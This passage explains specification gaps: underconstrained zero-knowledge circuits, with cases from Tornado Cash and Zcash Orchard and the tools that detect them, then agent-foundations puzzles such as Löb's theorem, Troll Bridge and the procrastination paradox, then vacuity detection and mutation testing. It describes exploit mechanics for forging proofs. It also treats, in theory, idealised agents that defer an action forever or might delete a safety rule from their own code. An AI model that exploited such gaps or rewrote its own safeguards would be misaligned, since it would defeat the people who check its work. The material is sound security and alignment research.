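Developers let the prover choose inv because this reduces the number of multiplications in the circuit. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in these systems, describes another way to check that a number is nonzero, which is to raise it to the power p − 1. The result is 1 for every nonzero number, but computing it takes hundreds of multiplications for a prime of realistic size. Checking an inverse that the prover supplies takes one multiplication. Every such shortcut lets the prover choose a value, and the equations must then restrict that choice.

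### Two missing characters in Tornado Cash

A circuit's source code has to tell the prover's software how to compute each value and also give the verifier an equation to check. Trail of Bits' *It pays to be Circomspect* (2022) explains how Circom, a popular language for circuits, separates the two tasks:

| Operator | Computes a value for the prover | Adds an equation for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
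| `<--` | Yes | No |
| `===` | No | Yes |
| `<==` | Yes | Yes |

Programmers sometimes need `<--` by itself. For example, Circom cannot turn the division 1/in directly into an equation, so the programmer computes it with `<--` and adds a suitable equation separately. If they forget the equation, ordinary tests still pass because an honest prover's software computes the right value. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* describes the same problem in halo2, another system for writing circuits.

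This mistake nearly emptied Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't match them to withdrawals. The service hashed deposits in pairs, then hashed the results in pairs, until only one number remained, called the *root*. To withdraw money, a user had to prove that they knew a deposit that led to the published root. The hash circuit set its output with this line:

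`outs[0] = S[nInputs - 1].xL_out;`

At the time, Circom's compiler treated `=` like `<--`, so no equation connected the hash's output to its calculation. A cheating prover could invent a deposit, enter the published root as the hash's output, and withdraw other people's money.

A security researcher found the bug in October 2019. The Tornado Cash team used it to drain the service before a thief could, then corrected the circuit by replacing `=` with `<==`, and moved the users' money to a new version. The current compiler rejects the original line.

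Circom's `assert` command can cause a similar mistake. *zkFuzz* (2025) describes a payment circuit that used `assert` to check that the sender had enough money. The command runs only on the prover's computer and adds no equation, so a cheating prover can remove it.

### What causes underconstrained circuits?

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly from security audits. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of the 99 were cases of underconstraint. The table gives the causes of those 95.

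| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The developer translated the program's logic into equations incorrectly. | 32 |
| The circuit does not restrict its inputs. | 25 |
| The circuit assigns a value without constraining it. | 14 |
| The developer reused another circuit unsafely. | 9 |
| The developer overlooked a feature of finite-field arithmetic. | 8 |
| Other | 7 |

The Tornado Cash bug belongs in the third row. Subtracting a payment of 5 from a balance of 3 can cause a finite-field error. In the field with p = 13, the new balance is 11, so the sender ends up richer unless another equation forbids the payment.

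Only one of the 99 circuit bugs made a circuit too strong, which probably understates how often developers make that mistake. Such a circuit rejects some honest provers, so ordinary tests can reveal the problem before an audit. The survey also concentrated on serious vulnerabilities, and accepting false claims usually does more damage than rejecting true ones.

### Asking for two witnesses

Many of these bugs leave more than one possible output for the same input. Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), look for such cases with an automatic solver. Let C(i, t, o) mean that input i, intermediate values t and output o satisfy the circuit's equations. The solver looks for values that make this formula true:

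C(i, t, o) ∧ C(i, t′, o′) ∧ o ≠ o′

A checker can search for two witnesses that the circuit accepts and that have equal inputs but different outputs. If it proves that none exist, the input determines the output.

Without the second equation in the zero test, the solver can return two solutions for in = 5, one with inv = 8 and out = 0, and another with inv = 0 and out = 1. With both equations, no input allows two different outputs. The prover can still choose any inv when in = 0, but this is harmless because out is always 1. *zkFuzz* reports that earlier tools wrongly flagged the correct zero test as faulty.

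Solvers often can't answer the question for a whole circuit. Pailoor and colleagues' tool, QED², therefore starts with simpler reasoning. If a circuit has the equations s = 3 × in² + 2 and out = s² − 4, the input determines s, and s determines the output. QED² calls the solver only for variables it can't settle this way.

They tested QED² on 163 circuits from widely used Circom libraries, with a limit of ten minutes each:

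| Equations in the circuit | Circuits | Output proved unique | Two witnesses found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 108 | 80 | 13 | 15 |
| 100 to 999 | 30 | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| 1,000 or more | 25 | 7 | 0 | 18 |

The 13 faulty circuits came from eight templates. One template, a decoder, should turn a number into a list with a 1 in the matching position and 0 everywhere else. Positions count from 0, so in a list of length two, the number 1 should become (0, 1). For each position i, the circuit required out[i] × (number − i) = 0. When the number is 1, this forces out[0] to be 0 but does not restrict out[1], because 1 − 1 = 0. Another equation required the list to sum to 0 or 1, so the circuit accepted (0, 0) as well as (0, 1). The decoder had the same gap as a zero test without its first equation, and its developers could repair it by using the complete zero test at each position.

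QED² gave no answer for 49 circuits, including most of the large ones. Some failures came from a circuit that adds points on an elliptic curve. To prove that the circuit's output is unique, the solver would have had to derive a theorem published in 2007. Adding the theorem as an axiom would have settled six more circuits.

A developer may also intend a circuit to allow two different outputs for the same input. For example, a square-root circuit may require only out² = in. With p = 13, both 2 and 11 are square roots of 4, and the developer may accept either.

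A unique output can also be wrong. A circuit whose only equation is out = 0 determines its output for every input, but it can't test whether an input is zero. Finding this fault requires a separate description of what the circuit should compute. Requiring a unique output is therefore a useful design rule, but it doesn't fully specify the circuit.

### How well do newer tools work?

In *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tested six tools on 70 real vulnerabilities in Circom code. When they isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 (46%). In whole projects, timeouts and errors were more common, and the tools found only 11 of the 56 vulnerabilities whose projects still compiled (20%). On isolated code, the tools found all six cases where a circuit assigned a value without constraining it, about half of the cases with missing input restrictions,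 and none of the six design errors. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so these figures don't show how much work the tools would save a reviewer.

Many developers now avoid writing circuits by using a *zkVM*, which can prove that any program compiled for a particular type of processor ran correctly. Every program uses the same equations, which describe the processor's instructions, so a missing equation can affect many applications at once. The security company Cantina describes a 2025 bug of this kind in the zkVM RISC Zero. The circuit did not properly constrain the registers from which an instruction reads its inputs.

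Testing a zkVM for such bugs means imitating a dishonest prover. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, run programs with known results and inject faults into the zkVM to see whether it still produces a proof that the verifier accepts. Their tool found 11 bugs in three of the six zkVMs tested. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies the same idea to four circuit languages and their compilers. It reports 13 bugs, seven of which could let someone prove a false claim. An older tool that tested only honest runs did not find those failures when given the same amount of time.

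Testing that changes one value at a time can miss bugs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a fuzzer that tries alternative values near the steps where an error seems most likely, but it misses 12 known bugs that require reasoning about several components together. Proofs could cover such cases, but Kolozyan and colleagues found no zero-knowledge virtual machine with a formal proof of the whole system.

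### Four years of possible counterfeiting in Zcash

The most serious recent case is in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. In its Orchard system, money is held as *notes*. Spending a note reveals a number called a *nullifier*, and the network rejects any nullifier that has been used before. This prevents double spending only if each note has exactly one nullifier.

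A note's nullifier depends on the owner's secret keys. To stop people using the wrong keys, the circuit was meant to enforce

address key = viewing key × base point,

where the viewing key comes from the owner's other keys, and the base point belongs to the note's address. The multiplication takes place on an elliptic curve, through repeated doubling and adding. The equations required most of these steps to use the same point, but did not require that point to be the note's base point.

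Ordinary multiplication modulo p = 13 shows why this mattered. Suppose the base point is 4 and the correct viewing key is 5, so the address key is 5 × 4 = 7. A cheater who uses 3 as the viewing key should fail, because 3 × 4 = 12. But if the cheater can replace the base point with 11, the check succeeds, because 3 × 11 = 7. The wrong keys also produce a new nullifier, so the network accepts the same note again.

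GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) traces the bug to a function that assigned a value without adding an equation. Tornado Cash had the same mistake in a different programming system. The bug had existed since Orchard's launch in May 2022, and several audits had missed it. The two-witness check could in principle have exposed it, because the same key and base point allowed different products, but most automatic tools supported only Circom, and Orchard uses halo2.

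Taylor Hornby found the bug on 29 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Hornby had been working on Zcash's security since April and directed the model to review this circuit. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, reports that Hornby and the model also wrote a working exploit, which created unlimited counterfeit money on a private test network. Zcash's developers suspended Orchard transactions within days and activated a corrected circuit on 3 June. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) reports that the currency lost more than 40% of its value after the disclosure.

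Nobody can tell from the transaction records whether someone had already used the bug to create money, because the proofs hide the values that would reveal it. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, since experts had missed the bug for years and few people had the skill to find it. These reasons make widespread abuse improbable, but they are weaker evidence that no single skilled person exploited the bug.

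A separate safeguard, called a *turnstile*, limits the possible damage. Zcash keeps a public count of the money entering and leaving Orchard and never lets more leave than has entered, so counterfeit notes could not increase the currency's total supply outside Orchard. But BlockSec notes that a thief could withdraw counterfeit money gradually without reaching the limit. The shortage would appear only when honest users tried to withdraw more than remained.

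### What thieves have exploited so far

Pailoor and colleagues wrote in 2023 that underconstrained circuits had led to the theft of several million dollars, citing Tornado Cash as an example. In that case, however, Tornado Cash's own team had taken the money to protect it. As of 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues had found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on any such proof system.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes the first two known exploits of live systems, in early 2026. In both cases, the developers had skipped the last step in generating the cryptographic keys, so anyone could forge a proof without a witness. An attacker took 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000, from a service called Veil. Friendly hackers emptied the other service, Foom, to protect roughly $1.4 million.

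In a larger theft that followed in June 2026, an attacker took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a retired payment system. In *How a Single Validation Mismatch Can Drain Millions*, Saravana Kumar attributes the theft to a mismatch between what the proof verified and what the payment contract then carried out. None of these three incidents is known to have involved a missing equation in a circuit, although a theft from Orchard that exploited one could have gone unnoticed.

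## What goes wrong when an agent reasons from axioms about its own actions?

An agent that chooses by proving theorems about its own actions can be misled by what its axioms permit, even without an adversary. Its theorems have the form "if I take this action, I get that much", and such a conditional is true whenever the agent does not take the action. The agent can therefore make a conditional vacuous just by choosing a different action, whereas the delivery robot had to block a door to make its contract vacuous.

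Such agents come from *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. They are deliberately simple, and some rely on proof searches that no computer could finish. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent A that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The universe U is a program that returns whatever amount A takes. A has the code of both programs, including its own. Suppose that it reasons in *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. A spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

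(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x > y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The rules of the universe suggest x = 5 and y = 10, so the agent should take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it takes the $5.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "PA proves P". The theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

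Anyone who trusts PA accepts □P → P for every P, but PA can prove □P → P only if it can prove P. For example, if P is 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", or that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter from a logic course, lists:

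- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means "if PA proves this sentence, then P". In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P. Now assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose □Ψ. Since Ψ implies □Ψ → P, the first two facts give □□Ψ → □P.
2. The third fact gives □□Ψ, so □P holds, and by assumption so does P.
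3. This proves □Ψ → P, which is equivalent to Ψ. So PA proves Ψ.
4. By the first fact, PA proves □Ψ. With step 3, it proves P.

### Five dollars instead of ten

In the choice between the two bills, let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 > 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
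4. A = 10 is false, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. P is therefore true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself by analysing the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 2 needs a long enough search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies once the limit is large enough. The self-fulfilling proof is useful there. If a program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate with each other.

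Adding more axioms would not correct the agent that takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, "if A takes the $10, it gets 0" is vacuously true, and no set of true axioms can refute it. The error is in the decision rule, which treats this conditional as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conditional a *spurious counterfactual*. Neither further reasoning nor experience corrects the mistake, since the agent never takes the $10 and sees what happens.

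This version of the agent looks for a reason to take the $5 and treats the $10 as the default. An agent that treats the two actions equally would find a value for each and take the action with the higher value. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses such an agent in *UDT with Known Search Order*. The agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, it tries the possible values in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove.

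Here the spurious proof depends on the order in which the agent tries values. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then every value for the $10 is provable, so the agent keeps whichever it tries first. Benson-Tilsen proves that if ties go to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first value it tries for the $10 is below both 5 and the first value it tries for the $5.

| First value tried for the $5 | First value tried for the $10 | Agent takes |
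|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

Looking for short proofs first avoids the problem in this universe, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if someone rewrites the universe's code so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof will be a spurious one.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a repair that Vladimir Nesov had proposed. The agent again has an oracle, and follows three steps:

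1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable value for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

The first step is called the *chicken rule*, after the game of chicken. Suppose PA proved the spurious claim that taking the $10 yields 0. PA also proves, from the universe's code alone, that taking the $10 yields 10, so it would prove that the agent won't take the $10. The first step would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, the spurious proof cannot exist, and the agent takes the $10.

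The agents that Benson-Tilsen studies need some form of this rule to guarantee the best result. An agent must start its search for every action at a value at least as high as that of any possible outcome, so an action that it could prove it would avoid would look like the best one available.

The rule has drawbacks. Slepnev's agent needs an oracle that no computer can provide, and it has no way to choose if some action has no provable value. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and notes that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. For agents that use probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

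An agent that is uncertain about its own actions can still misjudge the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The robot can calculate what happens if it goes right, but it will also expect the other consequences of damaged circuits. Making the robot explore at random gives it experience of both paths, but a random action can have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's source code might overlook a one-off random theft but would never hire a habitual thief.

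A more direct repair is to ask what *any* program that took the $10 would receive. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this gives the right answer in simple universes, where the payoff depends only on the action. But someone must first separate the agent from the rest of the universe, and these models are meant for studying agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning.

### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

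With the chicken rule in place, the agent takes the $10, but PA cannot prove that it won't take the $5. PA therefore has a model in which the agent takes the $5. This model cannot be the ordinary natural numbers, because there the agent takes the $10.

PA is a *first-order* theory, which means that its axioms can refer to all numbers but not to all sets of numbers. We can add a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite selection of them holds if c is a large enough ordinary number. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, and since every consistent first-order theory has a model, it has one too. In this model, all the axioms of PA hold, but c is larger than every ordinary number. Such models, and the extra numbers in them, are called *non-standard*.

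This is a gap in the axioms, which permit structures nobody meant to describe. Adding more first-order axioms doesn't close it, because the same argument applies to any first-order theory that is true of the ordinary numbers.

Since PA encodes proofs as numbers, a non-standard model can also contain non-standard "proofs", which nobody could write down. In a model where the agent takes the $5, a non-standard "proof" that it won't do so triggers the chicken rule, which makes it take the $5. The agent therefore evaluates taking the $5 by considering worlds in which its own logic has failed. This is harmless when the agent's reasons don't affect the payoff.

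### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem where the payoff does depend on the agent's reasons, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the first version means PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and staying is worth 0. The agent takes the action with the highest value it can prove.

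Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved a better value for crossing.
3. Crossing cannot have two values, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. But PA can also verify that the agent crosses, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So □C → C.

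By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and the agent stays where it is.

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove its logic consistent, but it is harder to defend for an agent that uses probabilities. This agent takes the action with the highest expected value, except that a chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing causes the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion yielded −0.000001 instead of −10, because it never weighs the risk against the gain of 10.

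Random exploration fails the same way if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski reports that one learning agent might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

Readers disagreed about whether this reasoning is wrong. One commenter on the post considered it sane because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do, so it had better not cross. Demski compared this to a chess player who rejects a move because "I would have to be insane to play it." The player has not examined the move, and may think it insane only because they never play it. This is a good objection to the agent's forecast, but it does not by itself offer a better way to forecast.

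Troll Bridge involves both a gap in the axioms and a defect in the decision rule. The gap is that the axioms of PA do not settle whether PA is consistent. An agent that reasoned in PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" could prove the original bridge safe and cross it. But the same argument would stop this agent if the troll tested the consistency of the stronger theory instead. The defect in the decision rule is that it evaluates an action by what taking it would reveal about the agent's logic.

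Demski concludes that agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to Troll Bridge. A proposal to judge conditionals by proof length runs into the same difficulty. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a mathematical form of the problem in which a conditional passes this test without describing a real consequence. Demski leaves open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it.

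### Putting off a button forever

An agent that can rewrite its own code has to predict what its later versions will do. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

Suppose the agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The default is to press it now, and the alternative is to wait one step with the same code. The agent reasons:

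1. Suppose I wait.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still fine, because the button will get pressed later.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I can wait.

The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. It arises only when the number of steps is unlimited, because an agent with a known last chance would have to press the button then.

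The mistake is step 3, which assumes □P → P for the agent's own theory. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □P → P for every P also proves every P, so it is inconsistent. The axioms are too strong here, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the decision rule was at fault.

Without this assumption, the agent has the opposite problem. If it reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot show that its next version's proofs are trustworthy. It presses the button immediately, as it should, but it also cannot approve obviously safe changes to its own code. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares show that it also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they prove the change is an improvement.

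One compromise is to give each version of the agent a different theory. Agent 1 uses T₁, agent 2 uses T₂ and so on, and each theory proves that the theorems of the next are true. No theory has to prove that its own theorems are true, and such a sequence can be consistent. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if these theories extend PA, they have only non-standard models.

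The button example shows why. Suppose each agent waits if its theory proves that a later agent will press the button. T₁ can prove this because agent 2 either presses or has a proof that a later agent will, and T₁ trusts that proof. The same holds for every other theory, so every agent waits. A finite proof that anyone can check shows that a particular agent waits, so T₁ can also prove that agent 1 waits, that agent 2 waits, and so on.

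T₁ therefore proves that some agent presses the button, and also proves, for each ordinary number, that the agent with that number does not. No finite proof derives a contradiction from these claims. In any model of T₁, an agent with a non-standard number presses the button. The statement that an agent presses it "at some finite time" is then true in the model, even though no agent presses it at a time given by an ordinary number. The axioms of trust are false of the ordinary numbers, and they remain consistent only because first-order arithmetic can't exclude non-standard ones.

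### Limited trust

The simplest repair is to start with a strong theory and use a weaker one after each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add the axiom that what Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless chain of theories by requiring each to prove only that the next is consistent. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent." For any particular n, PA can prove the condition by checking n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove the condition for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. If ZFC is consistent, every theory in the chain is consistent and proves only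 true statements about the natural numbers.

For goals such as "never destroy the world", an agent only needs to trust that its successor's theory is consistent, provided that a finite calculation can check each moment. If the successor proved that the world would never be destroyed and was wrong, the world would be destroyed at some definite moment. The successor's theory could also prove this by calculation, so it would contradict itself.

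An agent told to "eventually press the button" never reaches a step at which it has failed. Fallenstein and Soares suggest making later rewards count for less. If pressing is worth 1 now, ½ at the next step and ¼ after that, waiting is worth at most ½, so the agent presses now. This works, but it changes the goal, because delay did not matter in the original.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that there are endless chains of *1-consistent* theories, each of which proves the next one 1-consistent. If a 1-consistent theory proves that a checkable event will eventually happen, it will. Whether an agent presses the button is checkable if its proof search has a fixed limit. So if every agent's search is limited and one agent waits because it has proved in such a theory that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will press it. The agents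 therefore cannot put off pressing it forever.

If searches are unlimited, "this agent presses" means that no proof of any length exists, and no finite calculation can check that. Trusting claims that some agent eventually presses then requires *2-consistency*. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that when a chain is too complex for a program to list, whether it can exist depends on how it is described in arithmetic.

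Other researchers change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics with weaker axioms. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Probabilistic reasoning can still permit deferral, however, since Fallenstein had found the procrastination paradox in an earlier probabilistic system.

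*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to rewrite its own future choices. The paper's most detailed theorem requires the agent to know which decision rule it will use later, but not what it will choose. The theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes only one choice and that the agent does not underestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

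## How are gaps found before they are exploited?

In many of the cases so far, an attacker, a prover or a model in training reached a gap before the specification's author noticed it. Authors can also search for gaps by comparing the specification with something that reflects their intent, such as a working program, a list of examples or a second description of the task. For example, they can run provers on open conjectures or look for two witnesses in a circuit, and there are other methods for ordinary programs and hardware.

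### Replacing part of a formula

Suppose a hardware design must satisfy "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which in temporal logic is

G (request → F grant).

A *model checker* tests a temporal formula against every possible run of a design. If a wiring mistake prevents requests from ever occurring, the design can pass a formula about requests vacuously.

*Vacuity detection* exposes this by replacing part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy:

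1. Replace "F grant" with "false". The new formula, G (request → false), means that no request ever occurs.
2. Run the model checker again on the same design.
3. The design passes again. The original formula would hold even if grants were impossible, so the part about grants did no work.

If the design fails the new formula, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. The design satisfies the original formula, so a grant must follow that request. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls such a run an *interesting witness*, and an engineer can read it to see whether the design responds as intended.

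Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced the method in 1997 for a limited class of formulas. They reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a design might issue a grant at every step, whether or not there is a request. Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant, which this design also satisfies, so the condition about requests does not affect the result. Granting at every step may be a mistake, or it may be sensible for a resource with only one user.

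Ben-David and colleagues also point out that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. Replacing part of a specification with "true" and then with "false" is a sufficient test when that part occurs only once. It is not sufficient for "whenever the door is open, it is open at the next step", where "open" occurs twice. Replacing both occurrences with either value makes the statement trivially true, yet the original rules out a door that closes. A checker has to replace one occurrence at a time or consider replacements that change from step to step.

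Vacuity detection also applies to ordinary programs. Suppose the sorting specification requires only that each item be at most the next one. A program that returns the empty list would still meet the specification if "is at most the next one" were replaced with "false", because the list has no neighbouring items. Vacuity detection would therefore catch this program. It would miss a program that always returns 1, 2, 3, and it would report nothing for a program that sorts correctly. The specification is equally weak in all three cases, but vacuity detection only finds requirements that have no effect, not requirements that are missing.

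A vacuous specification can go unnoticed until the system is in use. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a smart contract that Notional Finance had verified and deployed. In January 2022, the company found that the contract let someone spend the same money twice. It had passed verification because part of its specification was vacuous.

### Changing the program

*Mutation testing* checks a specification by deliberately damaging the program. A tool makes a small change, such as replacing + with − or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier on the changed program, called a *mutant*. If the mutant still verifies, the specification permits both versions, and a person can decide whether it should.

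Suppose a program returns the items that two arrays have in common, and its specification requires every item in the result to be in both arrays. A mutant that never adds anything to the result returns the empty list and still verifies. The author can close the gap by also requiring the result to contain every item that is in both arrays.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs, producing 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants, excluding those that were invalid or exceeded the time limit. In total, 30,459 mutants survived, including 11,035 in procedures with postconditions.

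Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. Of the 284, 157 behaved exactly like the original program and so revealed no gap, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 remained unresolved. The 77 came from only five specifications, three of which other researchers had already found to be weak. One of the five, for inserting a number into a search tree, allowed the program to return the tree unchanged.

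The percentage of rejected mutants is therefore a poor measure of a specification's quality. Most survivors in the sample were harmless, but a single survivor can show that the specification omits the program's main purpose.

Ji and Xu reduce the manual work by also running each mutant through the program's ordinary tests. Their tool, FAST, interprets the results as follows:

| Does the mutant verify? | Does it pass the tests? | Interpretation |
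|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The specification omits something that the tests check. |
| Yes | Yes, and they cover the change | The author probably meant to allow both versions. |
| Yes | Yes, but they do not cover the change | A person has to decide. |
| No | Yes | The tests may be too weak. |
| No | No | Both work as they should. |

FAST was first tried on the payment contracts of Diem, a digital currency project. The code had 404 places where a change could be made, and 16 mutants survived verification. Thirteen of these revealed real omissions in the specification, eight of which the tests also caught. In one mutant, an account's sequence number no longer increased after a transaction. The number stops an attacker from resubmitting an old transaction, but the specification did not require it to change. Of the other three mutants, one was equivalent to the original and two used freedom that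 the specification left on purpose.

Amazon's TLS library, s2n, has 6,772 such places, too many for FAST to try every combination of changes. Instead, FAST prioritises mutants that cause fewer verification errors and changes them further until some pass. In 72 hours it found 348 that passed. Ji and Xu examined 22 of these, giving priority to those that failed tests, and found 21 omissions. Because of that priority, the share of omissions among all 348 may be lower.

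One s2n mutant combined two changes that failed verification separately but passed together, disabling a check that a block of memory was valid. A tool that made only one change at a time would have missed this gap.

Mutation can also miss a gap because many verifiers need hints from the programmer, such as a statement of what stays true throughout a loop. If a change makes a hint false, the mutant fails verification even though it satisfies the specification. Ji and Xu acknowledge that such failures can hide gaps.

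### Changing the specification

IronSpec, which Goldweber and colleagues built for Dafny, changes the specification while keeping the program the same. If the existing proof still works with a stricter specification, the original permitted something the program never does. The developer then has to decide whether the original was meant to permit it.

Changing the specification has the advantage that a verifier can often compare the new version with the original automatically. IronSpec discards versions that are vacuous, equivalent to the original, or weaker than it. It then reruns the full proof for the rest and reports the strictest of those that still pass.

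Goldweber and colleagues combined this with two simpler techniques and found ten faults, all confirmed by the developers, in the specifications of six real verified systems.

| Technique | What it does | Faults it first pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | Looks for postconditions that ignore the input or leave some of the output open | 5 |
| Spec-testing proofs | Try to prove that the specification permits or forbids a chosen case | 3 |
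| Specification mutation | Makes the specification stricter and reruns the proof | 2 |

The sanity check found the most faults, although it doesn't run the verifier. It would flag the sorting specification, which requires only ascending order and never mentions the input. In Amazon's encryption library, it flagged the main procedures for encrypting and decrypting. Their postconditions covered only some fields of the result, so a version that always returned a single zero byte could have passed. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

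The three faults revealed by spec-testing proofs were all in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared ledger even if some of them cheat. Its specification includes a model of what a cheating computer can do. Goldweber and colleagues expected this model to let a cheater copy signatures from any message it received, but the proof failed because the model allowed copying only from certain types of message.

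Removing this restriction also broke the protocol's safety proof. The restriction had concealed two other faults, which let computers send signatures they had never received. The original proof had passed because the three faults roughly cancelled out.

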